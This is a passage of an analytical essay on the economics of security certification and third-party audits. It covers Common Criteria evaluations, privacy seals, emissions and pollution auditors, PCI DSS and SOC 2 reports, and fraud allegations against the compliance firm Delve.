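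All these accounts come from Anderson, who had been involved in about half a dozen Common Criteria disputes when he wrote the chapter. He concedes that people called him in only when something had gone wrong, so his cases can't show how often laboratories gave in to pressure.

The threat of losing their licences was supposed to keep laboratories honest. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, no matter how many vulnerabilities later turned up in products it had evaluated, and Murdoch and colleagues still knew of none in 2012. The tachograph dispute suggests that governments are reluctant to punish a laboratory because doing so also casts doubt on every certificate based on its work.

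### What evaluation cost, and what it improved

Commercial laboratories evaluated far more products than the government had. The Orange Book evaluators had completed 76 evaluations in about fifteen years. GAO counted about 20 evaluated products in the American programme in January 2002 and 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. But officials still had to review every laboratory's work. NIAP lost about ten reviewers in the 2005 financial year, and training a replacement took one to two years.

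Evaluation was cheap only for the government. Schaffer, an official of the American programme quoted in a 2004 web page titled *Common Criteria*, said laboratories reported that EAL2 testing cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, while EAL4 cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. GAO's charts for EAL2 to EAL4, also based on laboratory data, have scales that stop at $350,000 and 25 months, so a cost of $750,000 was probably unusual by 2006.

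These figures leave out part of the vendor's effort. Laboratory staff told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to write the required documents before testing could begin. Vendors and laboratories gave very different evaluation times because vendors counted from the day they decided to seek a certificate, while laboratories counted from the contract to the end of testing. Nextgov's *GAO* (2006), a news article about the audit, quotes a Cisco manager who considered six months ideal but said 10 to 18 months was common. Of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 complained that the approved list didn't contain the latest versions.

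Evaluation did lead to improvements. NIAP officials told GAO that laboratories found software flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved the way they developed software. According to Schaffer's more modest figures from 2004, the tests had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of products. These claims come from people with an interest in the programme, but they suggest that evaluation was more than paperwork.

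According to Schaffer, every product evaluated until then had been approved. This doesn't prove that the laboratories were lenient, because vendors could fix a flaw and try again, or remove the flawed feature from the evaluation and keep selling it. But since every evaluated product passed, passing could not help a buyer choose among them, so the assurance level mattered more.

Nobody could show how much the spending on evaluation improved security. GAO found that NIAP had never collected figures on flaws and fixes, partly because laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with vendors. The Department of Defense accepted a recommendation to start collecting them. Shapiro, one of the scheme's strongest critics, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that evaluation was no worse than other forms of inspection but "not cost-effective".

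### Standard profiles and repeatable tests

The American authorities later dropped assurance levels and adopted a rule called exact conformance. Every product in a category now has to meet the same protection profile, and the vendor cannot add or omit requirements. In 2014 the members of the international recognition arrangement also moved toward shared profiles. They had accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4, but now accepted them only up to EAL2 unless the product followed a profile that members had developed together. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria made exact conformance part of the standard.

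A profile of this kind prescribes tests. To check encryption in a network device, for example, an evaluator offers the device one algorithm at a time and records which ones it accepts. If the vendor claims twelve combinations of algorithms and the device supports nine, the laboratory will notice. Two laboratories that follow the same instructions should reach the same verdict, so a vendor gains less by looking for a lenient laboratory. A product without a required function cannot pass. Patel describes an appliance that had nowhere to store its own logs, although the profile required log storage, and rewriting the security target could not have solved that problem.

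Even these tests leave some room for judgement. When an evaluator enters a wrong password over an encrypted connection, a recording of the network traffic shows that the device closed the connection, but not why. Proof that it did so because the password was wrong depends partly on the evaluator's notes.

The main loss is that a vendor who wants to prove an unusually careful design gets the same certificate as a competitor who barely meets the profile. The common profile for network devices requires only the most basic grade of vulnerability analysis, the one used at EAL1. The loss may be smaller than the drop from EAL4 suggests, because evaluators at EAL4 looked only for obvious vulnerabilities, and few ordinary commercial products had been certified at a higher level.

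Buyers clearly gained comparability, but it is less clear that they gained speed. Patel writes in 2026 that evaluations still take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He worked as an evaluator between 2019 and 2021, so his first-hand experience is of the new system. In terms of the six steps, officials deliberately replaced a measure of depth with a more uniform one, partly to limit the vendor's influence over the result. The account of displacement does not predict that motive.

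### Vulnerabilities in certified products

For many years the debate over certificates relied on anecdotes. Researchers at Masaryk University in Brno then built sec-certs, a set of programs that download all published Common Criteria documents and match certified products with flaws listed in the US government's public vulnerability database. Janovsky and colleagues used sec-certs to study 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates.

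They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 (about 5%) of the active certificates and 274 (about 7%) of the archived ones. About 59% of these vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The other 41% were already public, although vendors may have fixed some of them before certification. The most common types, such as buffer overflows, were much the same as in open-source software.

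The study also tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities, using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two rankings are unrelated. The correlation between assurance level and number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between assurance level and average severity was −0.28, so products with higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities. The depth of vulnerability analysis alone correlated slightly more strongly with severity, at −0.34.

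A correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rank, although Janovsky and colleagues describe the links with severity as strong. It also doesn't show that the examination made the products safer, because high levels are easier to reach with small, simple products, which may have fewer dangerous flaws anyway. But if the examination did make them safer, the American profiles reduced one of the parts of an evaluation that mattered most.

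The data have other limits. The programs found matching database entries for only 684 certificates. When the researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand, 89% of the matches were right. The results are therefore a lower bound on known vulnerabilities, and a matched flaw may lie in a part of the product that the laboratory never examined. The study also has no comparison group of uncertified products, so it can't show whether certification helps.

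The researchers read 25 official updates issued after certification for products found to have a vulnerability. One update left the vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual to ensure that it stayed switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several dismissed a flaw as outside the target of evaluation, with the reasons given only in an unpublished report. Vendors or authorities had apparently ended 43 certificates within a year, but only two of those products had a known vulnerability, so discovered flaws were probably not the usual reason.

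### Smartcards, where deep assessment survived

Smartcards still undergo demanding examinations that most other products never had. Attackers can take a bank card or passport chip home and work on it for months, and its software is small enough to study closely. Card issuers are also large, well-informed buyers who can lose a lot of money to fraud, even if they pass on some of the losses.

Laboratories that evaluate smart cards attack them and rate how hard each attack was. They give an attack points for the time it took, the skill, equipment and inside knowledge of the design it required, and the number of sample cards it used up. To pass at a given level, a card must resist every attack whose total falls below a threshold. The rating still depends on how good the laboratory is, because a weak team may miss an easy attack. But a buyer learns something about how hard the card is to break,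 which they can't learn from an EAL4 certificate for an operating system.

The rating can still mislead someone who doesn't read the details. Anderson found that an early smartcard profile required resistance to physical attack but contained an admission, a hundred pages in, that competent attackers would succeed. He thought few lay readers would understand the admission.

In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. A library for generating cryptographic keys produced weak ones, which made it possible to recover private keys. Unlike the IBM 4758's banking software, this library was part of the certified product, and the laboratories that examined it missed the flaw.

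The certificates were little help in identifying who was affected. An Austrian health-service provider's memo reached all EU members on 20 June 2017, but it named two products that another company had built on the chips. Estonia, whose identity cards used the faulty library, learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could vote online with those cards. Janovsky and colleagues later traced references from the two named products to Infineon's chip certificates, and from there to more than a hundred other certificates. The certificate for Estonia's cards was not among them, because the cards used the same library on a different certified chip.

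In September 2024 the French security firm NinjaLab disclosed another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library. It had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of vulnerability analysis. An attacker needed physical access to the device, along with specialised equipment and skill, but smartcard laboratories specialise in physical attacks of this sort. The evaluations were probably not all independent, since laboratories can reuse earlier results for a component that many products share.

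The sec-certs figures can't show whether smartcards are safer than other certified products. The database contained only two distinct flaws in certified smartcards, affecting 23 certificates, and the researchers excluded smartcards from their analysis because the industry rarely reports flaws in them. The main argument for smartcard evaluation is its method, in which skilled people try to break the product and record how much effort it took.

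The European Union made this method central to its own certification scheme, which it adopted in January 2024 as Regulation 2024/482 and has applied since February 2025. The scheme still uses the Common Criteria and commercial laboratories, but its two levels, "substantial" and "high", depend on the depth of the vulnerability analysis. A national authority must either issue a "high" certificate itself or authorise the body that does. Certificates normally last no more than five years, and their holders must deal with vulnerabilities that appear during that time.

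## The economic explanation of weak certificates, and experiments that tested it, 2001 to 2013

Laboratories that compete for vendors' fees are one case of a wider problem, which Ross Anderson described in 2001 in *Why Information Security is Hard*. He argued that insecurity was due at least as much to bad incentives as to the inadequate technology engineers usually blamed, such as weak encryption or poor access controls. He also argued that economists already had the tools to explain those incentives.

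One of his examples was cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. These countries differ in more than their liability rules, but better technology can't easily explain the lower American losses.

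Anderson's general rule was to expect trouble wherever the party that could protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. Software vendors also have other reasons to neglect security. The first product to attract many users often keeps them, so vendors benefit from releasing early and fixing flaws later. Strict security also makes work harder for outside developers, whose programs help the vendor attract those users. Vendors might still take more care if customers would pay more for secure products, but customers can rarely tell which products are secure.

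### The market for lemons

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons" explains what happens next. In Anderson and Fuloria's version, 100 used cars are for sale in a town. Fifty are reliable and worth $2,000 each, and fifty are lemons, which keep breaking down and are worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers don't. A car picked at random is worth $1,500 on average, so buyers won't pay more than that. Nobody with a reliable car wants to sell at that price, so only lemons are left on the market, and the price falls to about $1,000. Someone willing to pay $2,000 for a reliable car then can't buy one.

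Anderson and Moore apply this to antivirus software. If buyers can't tell a $10 program from a better one that costs $20, they might as well buy the cheap one. The owner of a good car can keep driving it, but a software vendor may never build the better product. Good products can disappear from such a market even if no vendor lies.

Car dealers address the problem by inspecting used cars and offering guarantees. A guarantee is convincing because a dealer who gave one with every lemon would lose money on repairs. A security certificate is equally convincing only if it costs the seller of a bad product more than the seller of a good one.

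### When a certificate separates good vendors from bad

The economist Michael Spence worked out the condition for job applicants. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, so they look at qualifications, which are informative only if productive people find them easier to get. The same reasoning works for certificates. Suppose a certificate brings in extra revenue R. A vendor with a good product must spend c₁ to get it, and a vendor with a bad product must spend c₂. The good vendor will buy the certificate if c₁ < R, and the bad vendor will stay away if c₂ > R. The certificate therefore separates the two only if

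c₁ < R < c₂.

Let R be $50,000. The costs in the table are invented.

| Price level | Cost to good vendor | Cost to bad vendor | Who gets certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $20,000 | $80,000 | Only the good vendor |
| Half | $10,000 | $40,000 | Both |
| Triple | $60,000 | $240,000 | Neither |

At the original prices, the good vendor gains $30,000 from certification and the bad vendor would lose $30,000. If both costs halve, the bad vendor gains $10,000 by getting certified. Every product then has the certificate, so buyers can't use it to tell good products from bad. With these numbers, cutting both costs by more than 37.5% makes the certificate uninformative, because the bad vendor's cost falls below $50,000. A large price rise also makes it uninformative, because the good vendor stops getting certified.

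The effect of a reform therefore depends on whose costs it reduces. If laboratories accept design documents that careful vendors already keep, those vendors save money and careless ones save little. Replacing the laboratory with a self-assessment form helps careless vendors most.

Vendors may keep paying for a certificate that no longer distinguishes good vendors from bad ones, because once all their rivals have it, a product without it looks suspicious. The certificate can still make customers safer, even if it doesn't help them choose, when the bad vendor spends its $40,000 on repairing the product.

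The revenue R also depends on why buyers want the certificate, and they may want it for reasons other than security. If someone forges your digital signature, you could ask a court to let your experts examine the signing device's full documentation. Anderson warned that a court might be less willing to order this if the device had a Common Criteria certificate. The certificate would then make it harder for you to dispute the signature, which helps whoever wants to hold you to it. He wrote that a cynic might think this was why vendors of products that shift liability were so enthusiastic about the Common Criteria.

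### A test on website privacy seals

TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year to display a privacy seal meant to reassure visitors. It relied mainly on applicants' own assessments of their practices, so a dishonest site could get the seal about as cheaply as an honest one. By the reasoning above, visitors should learn little from such a seal.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested this with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs visited websites automatically. The programs entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages that arrived. They also installed each piece of software the sites offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, compared its verdicts on about half a million of the most popular sites with the membership lists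 of TRUSTe and a competitor, BBBOnLine.

| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is a good sign only if trustworthy sites have it more often than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal appeared on about 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy sites and 38 of every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. The difference remained after Edelman adjusted for the sites' popularity and whether their addresses ended in .com or .org. It was smaller but still statistically significant among sites with web forms or downloads, where there is more for SiteAdvisor to flag.

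Anderson and Fuloria summarise this by saying that certified sites are more than twice as likely as uncertified ones to be malicious. The ratio is right, but "malicious" is too strong, since SiteAdvisor also penalised sites for sending a lot of email or linking to bad sites, which TRUSTe's rules allowed. About 95% of the sites with the seal passed SiteAdvisor's tests. Anderson and Moore give the two rates as about 3% and 8%, which don't match the 2009 table.

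TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected Edelman's conclusion when he published an earlier version. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to get the seal, that every successful applicant had to change something first, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. It also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman named was on its list only because of a database error. If that site was among the 50, removing it lowers the rate to 5.3%.

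The two sides also disagreed about enforcement. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. TRUSTe said complaints had led it to expel Gratis Internet, a company that New York's attorney general later sued. Edelman noted that TRUSTe had investigated the same company in 2004 and cleared it.

Edelman couldn't tell from his data why sites with the seal were worse. His explanation is adverse selection, in which bad sites are especially keen to get certified. An unknown site with something to hide may gain much more from a seal than a famous shop would. Alternatively, sites may have behaved worse once they had the seal, because visitors had become less suspicious. Edelman couldn't check this because he had only one set of ratings. The business model may also be responsible, since a company that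 makes its money from personal data has more reason both to buy a privacy seal and to send a lot of email.

He applied the same ratings to old membership lists. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was rated untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of its members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. This would make sense if respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation and worse sites later took advantage of it. But a site that was honest in 1998 and became untrustworthy in 2005 counts as untrustworthy in every year, so the early figures are uncertain.

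BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Edelman credits these checks for its better result, but three bad sites are too few to show much. The difference from other sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate had the opposite sign and was also not significant.

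BBBOnLine closed its stricter privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had chosen to take part. By then it had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants. Its less demanding "Reliability" seal had about 50,000 members. This resembles the fifth step of displacement, in which deeper assessment loses customers, though nobody has shown that sites left one seal for the other.

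### Sellers may not know either

*The Market for Silver Bullets* (Grigg, 2008) replaces Akerlof's model with one in which sellers of security know no more than buyers. A vendor can check that a burglar alarm beeps, but not that it prevents burglaries. If the vendor tests the alarm with an employee posing as a burglar, the employee lacks a burglar's knowledge. A real burglar hired for the test may be dishonest or unlike most burglars, and other burglars will look for whatever the test missed. Grigg uses the term "silver bullet" for a product traded under this mutual ignorance.

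He thinks buyers in this market choose mainly to avoid blame. For example, suppose one bank has a firewall, a second gives its customers password tokens and a third monitors its network. If thieves rob the first bank, the other two point out that it had no tokens or monitoring. The bad publicity may cost the first bank more than the theft did.

Each bank can protect itself from such comments by buying whatever the others have. If all three products together cost less than the expected damage to a bank's reputation, every bank buys all three, and nobody needs to find out whether any of them works. A bank that drops a useless product can be blamed after the next theft. A bank that tries something new pays extra, and its competitors have a reason to ridicule the idea, since they would otherwise have to buy it too. The shared list, known as best practice, therefore changes slowly, while attackers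 keep adapting to it.

The two models suggest different remedies. In a market for lemons, a well-designed certificate reveals what the vendor knows. In Grigg's market the vendor has little to reveal, and a new certificate may just become another item on everyone's list. He would prefer companies to share information about their breaches, and he welcomed a Californian law that required them to notify people whose identity data they had lost.

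Grigg admits that his evidence is anecdotal. A survey commissioned by Microsoft and RSA later found that nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) concedes that this doesn't help decide between the two models. Buyers are ignorant in both, and the survey did not establish what vendors know.

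Both could be partly right. A vendor knows whether it reviewed its code and how many reported flaws it left unrepaired, but not how many flaws nobody has found. A certificate could therefore distinguish careful vendors from careless ones, even if it couldn't be used to predict which product will survive an attack.

### Why assessors become lenient

Common Criteria laboratories have a reason to please whoever pays them, and researchers have found signs of the same pressure in credit ratings. These ratings estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower often pays for them.

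*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes two studies of whether business interests affect credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one rating agency that both assessed complex bundles of debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

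Competition can increase the pressure. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites Becker and Milbourn's finding that credit ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Bennett and Pierce's team studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 11,423 private facilities in New York State. Most of these were garages that also did repairs, so a satisfied customer could be worth thousands of dollars a year in other work. The state fixed the price of a test, so facilities couldn't compete on price.

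Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Each additional competitor made less difference than the one before, but the effect continued up to the sixth. New facilities, which had few regular customers, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones. Facilities whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less.

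A high pass rate could mean that the cars were clean, so Bennett and colleagues used a change in the testing method to check. Cars built before 1996 took a tailpipe test, which an inspector could fake by testing a different car. From 2004, newer cars took a test that read the car's own computer. Competition was associated with significantly more leniency for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. Cleaner cars alone can't easily explain that pattern, although the researchers could not assign competitors to facilities at random.

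Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found another sign of manipulation. The number of cars with a given emissions result dropped sharply at the legal limit. When the state tightened the limit, more than half the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

This research supports a common complaint about Common Criteria laboratories. The comparison between test methods also somewhat supports replacing an evaluator's judgement with a fixed procedure, as the American protection profiles do.

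### An experiment on pollution auditors

The strongest evidence that reform can work comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Starting in 1996, a court required plants there with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and send a report to the state regulator.

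The system's safeguards limited an audit team to 15 plants a year, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed auditors to be decertified for filing false reports. But plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Taking the readings cost more than that at most plants, so auditors were presumably inventing some of them. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

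Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. In each region, they randomly assigned half the plants to a new system with four parts:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, which covered the cost of measurement and left a modest profit.
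3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and at the same spot. The auditors knew the odds but not when the agency would visit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were, judged by these re-checks.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the technical agencies made the same kind of unannounced visits to a random sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with independent readings in both groups.

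Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings lay just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the same auditor reported higher pollution for plants in the new system. Differences in honesty or skill between auditors therefore can't explain the result.

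About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers surveyed all the plants and found that average pollution in the new system had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from accurate reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

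Unlike the studies of seals and emissions tests, this was a randomised experiment, so it can show that the new system caused the improvement, but not which of the system's four parts did, because the plants received them all together. Duflo and colleagues offer some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year. They also warn that their results may not apply to other industries. When they published, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

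### Could re-checks work in security?

A second pollution reading shows fairly directly whether the first was honest. But in security, a second team may find a flaw that the first missed even though both worked hard.

Suppose that every product has one serious flaw, which a careful team finds half the time and a careless team a tenth of the time. If a careful second team re-checks the work, it will find a flaw that the first team missed in 25% of products if the first team was careful, and in 45% if it was careless. With Gujarat's limit of 15 audits a year and a 20% re-check rate, each team would face three re-checks a year. A careful team would then have a 58% chance that re-checks find at least one flaw it missed, while a careless team would have a 17% chance that they find none. Even after 30 re-checks of a team, a regulator would still mistake one kind of team for the other about one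 time in eight.

Some security checks are as easy for a second assessor to repeat as a pollution reading, such as whether a company has installed its updates or whether a device accepts outdated encryption. But if auditors' pay depends only on these checks, the several-task model predicts that they will neglect their other work.

Planted flaws might work better than re-checks. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and watches whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could similarly hide a known flaw in a product before an audit. With the numbers above, a careful team would find 50% of the planted flaws and a careless team 10%, a gap twice as wide as with re-checks. The flaws would have to resemble real ones. The vendor might need to help insert them, and would have to keep them secret from the auditor.

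Random assignment and central payment don't depend on re-checks, so security regulators could copy them more easily. But the Gujarat experiment doesn't show that they would work alone. An auditor chosen at random from all licensed laboratories might know nothing about the product. Regulators would also need power over vendors. A plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, but a vendor that dislikes its assigned auditor can give up a voluntary certificate and keep selling the product.

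## Compliance reports as a condition of sale, 2004 to 2026

The plants in Gujarat needed audits because a court had ordered them, whereas many companies now buy security audits because a customer won't sign a contract without one. A firm that hands its payroll to a software vendor could send its own experts to examine the vendor. But if 100 customers each spend $15,000 on an examination, the total is $1.5 million, and the vendor's engineers answer the same questions 100 times. One shared report at $30,000 costs $300 per customer, but the customers then depend on an assessor whom none of them chose.

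### The card industry's standard

Visa, MasterCard and three other card companies published the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, in December 2004. Its twelve main requirements range from firewalls and encryption to written policies. The card companies impose the standard on the banks that process shops' payments, and those banks impose it on the shops by contract. The card companies fine the banks for violations, and the banks pass the fines on to the shops.

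Larger merchants face closer checks. A merchant with more than six million Visa transactions a year needs an annual on-site assessment, usually by an outside firm that the merchant hires. Most small merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire. Many merchants also need a quarterly automated scan, which they fail if it finds a flaw above a set severity score.

The standard also requires larger merchants to have a penetration test every year, in which skilled people try to break in. This requirement probably led some companies to pay for deeper testing that they would otherwise have skipped.

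### Target, and the reply that breached companies had lapsed

The American retailer Target passed its PCI assessment in September 2013, according to Gregg Steinhafel, its chief executive at the time. Between 27 November and 15 December, thieves took about 40 million card numbers from its tills. They had entered the network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor.

Target hired consultants from Verizon within days of discovering the theft. The journalist Brian Krebs obtained their confidential report and wrote in 2015 that the consultants had reached the tills in one store by breaking into a deli scale in another. This shows how much a skilled attacker could still do at a company that had just passed its September assessment. It doesn't prove that the assessor was careless, because PCI DSS only recommended isolating the tills from the rest of the network.

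Two banks that had issued some of the stolen cards sued Target and Trustwave, the firm they said had assessed Target, but soon dropped the case. The banks were relying parties because they had to replace the cards, but they had no contract with the assessor.

The card industry already had a standard reply to such cases. Heartland, a payment processor, passed its assessment in April 2008 and disclosed a very large theft of card data the following January. Visa's chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, said that nobody had yet found a breached company that was compliant at the time of its breach. She may well have been right, because systems change after an assessor leaves and assessors examine only samples.

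But the same would be true of most companies that nobody had robbed. PCI DSS breaks its twelve requirements into more than 200 detailed ones. If a company meets each of 200 requirements 99% of the time, and lapses are independent, it meets all of them at once only 13% of the time. Verizon reported that about 28% of the organisations it checked in 2019 were still fully compliant between annual assessments. Investigators also search much harder for a lapse after a theft, and they know how the thieves got in.

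If every breach leads to a finding of non-compliance, no breach can count against the standard. Herley made the same complaint about password advice. A fairer test would count companies as compliant from the day they passed, whatever investigators found later, and compare their breach rate with that of similar companies that had failed or never applied. Alternatively, investigators could inspect a random group of unbreached companies just as thoroughly as the breached ones. If lapses were much more common among the breached companies, that would be evidence that compliance helps.

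### What a SOC 2 report says

PCI DSS covers card data. For other data, American business customers usually ask for a SOC 2 report, an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over its information systems. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) introduced it around 2011. Before then, vendors had been advertising an older type of report, designed for audits of financial statements, as proof of security.

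The AICPA sets the criteria, and only licensed independent accountants may carry out the examination. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Security is compulsory, and the company decides whether to include the other four.

The company also chooses its own controls. If a criterion says that only authorised people should have access to data, one company could promise to close the accounts of departing staff within a day, and another within two weeks. The accountant has to judge whether each control is suitable for the criterion, but both companies could receive a clean opinion. The company selects and pays the accountant, as with the Common Criteria laboratories.

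In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. The accountant tests samples to form this second opinion. If a company forgets to close the account of one departing employee in twenty, a random sample of 25 departures will contain no failure about 28% of the time.

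A clean opinion means the accountant has reasonable assurance that, within the part of the company the report covers, the controls met the criteria in all material respects. The accountant does not claim that an attacker would fail. Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), says a Type 2 report "was never meant to be a security guarantee".

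A law firm warns on Mondaq that customers accept compliance reports without checking which systems they cover, when the testing took place or how independent the auditor was. The firm adds that people who manage American workplace benefit plans may fall short of their legal duty of prudence if they merely collect a report.

### Price, time and the sales pitch

Independent figures on the cost of SOC 2 are scarce, because most people who publish prices sell compliance services. Accounts of how long it takes have the same problem. In Sacra's *Sam Li and Austin Ogilvie, co-CEOs of Laika, on the compliance-as-a-service business*, a founder recalls that his 12-person insurance company expected the process to take four weeks but still had no report after six months. He went on to start a company that sells compliance software, so he has a reason to remember the process as painful.

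Software companies such as Vanta, Laika and Delve offered to shorten the compliance process by collecting evidence automatically and supplying standard policies. They sold the result as a way to win customers. Vanta's chief executive, Christina Cacioppo, told Fortune (2024) that compliance should be a "revenue-driver" because each certification opens up new markets. Constantin (2026) reports in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing* that Scytale, a competitor, sent an LED truck around New York's Tech Week in 2026 with the message that your prospect had just asked for SOC 2 and you didn't have it.

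Cacioppo also argued that tying security to revenue would produce more security. That is plausible for a start-up that would otherwise do almost nothing, like the careless vendor in the earlier invented example, but it works only if getting the report requires some security work.

A manual penetration test is expensive because its price depends mainly on skilled hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, 200 hours would cost $40,000. A former Delve client, writing anonymously as DeepDelver (2026) in *Delve*, describes being offered SOC 2 for $15,000, bargaining that down to $13,000, and getting $6,000 after mentioning a competitor. The final price also included ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid for testers at $30 an hour. According to DeepDelver, the client's company received only an automated scan,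 although the security page Delve hosted for it also listed a penetration test.

### The allegations against Delve

Two students who had left MIT founded Delve in 2023, and by mid-2025 investors valued it at $300 million. Delve promised compliance within days. Its sales staff told DeepDelver's company that the work would take ten hours instead of the hundreds it used to take.

In December 2025 someone emailed several hundred Delve clients and told them that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. Some of the clients shared what they knew with each other, and DeepDelver published the result in March 2026. DeepDelver mainly alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed them. It also alleges that Delve's platform supplied minutes of board meetings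 that never took place and three ready-made security incidents for the client to accept as a drill.

According to IANS's summary of the analysis of the leaked reports, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical standard language, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type 2 reports contained the same auditor's conclusions, word for word.

Delve denied the allegations. It said that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what DeepDelver called pre-filled evidence was a set of standard templates. According to Inc., it also argued that similarities between reports came from templates common in the industry. In an April video, the founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", as quoted in *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student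 newspaper, The Tech.

The auditors who issued the 493 reports could still have tested each company properly. Accountants deliberately use standard wording in their opinions, and a repeated grammatical error shows only that the reports came from the same template.

The identical conclusions are harder to explain. *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a hostile article by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, quotes a sentence from all 259 Type 2 reports stating, with a word missing, that no security incidents were reported. If each company independently had a 5% chance of an incident during the period, the chance of none in 259 companies would be about two in a million. At 1% each, it would be 7%. Small start-ups observed for three months may have few incidents, or may not notice them, so the sentence is suspicious but not conclusive.

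The timing of the conclusions matters most, because nobody can know whether a control worked throughout a period that hasn't ended. A conclusion written before the period ends can't be the result of testing. An innocent explanation would be that the drafts contained placeholder text that auditors were supposed to replace. The auditors' working papers could show whether this is true, but they have not been published.

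Delve's main defence also raises questions about the auditors. If they alone were responsible for the opinions, they were responsible for signing 259 identical conclusions. DeepDelver says that more than 99% of Delve's clients in the preceding six months used one of two audit firms, Accorp or Gradient. Delve replied that customers could choose their auditors and that firms in its network were widely used.

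Clients had little reason to object. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and that it used a security page Delve had filled in before the work began to help close deals. The company worried that the evidence would never pass an audit, but Delve said none of its clients had ever failed one. The clients' own customers had the most to lose, but each saw a single report that looked normal. Only someone comparing many reports could see the repetition.

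Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. WeMoral reports that a class action naming Delve began in a federal court in California on 21 April 2026. Neither the removal nor the lawsuit is an official finding of fraud, and Corporate Compliance Insights stresses that the allegations are unproven.

### The accountants' response

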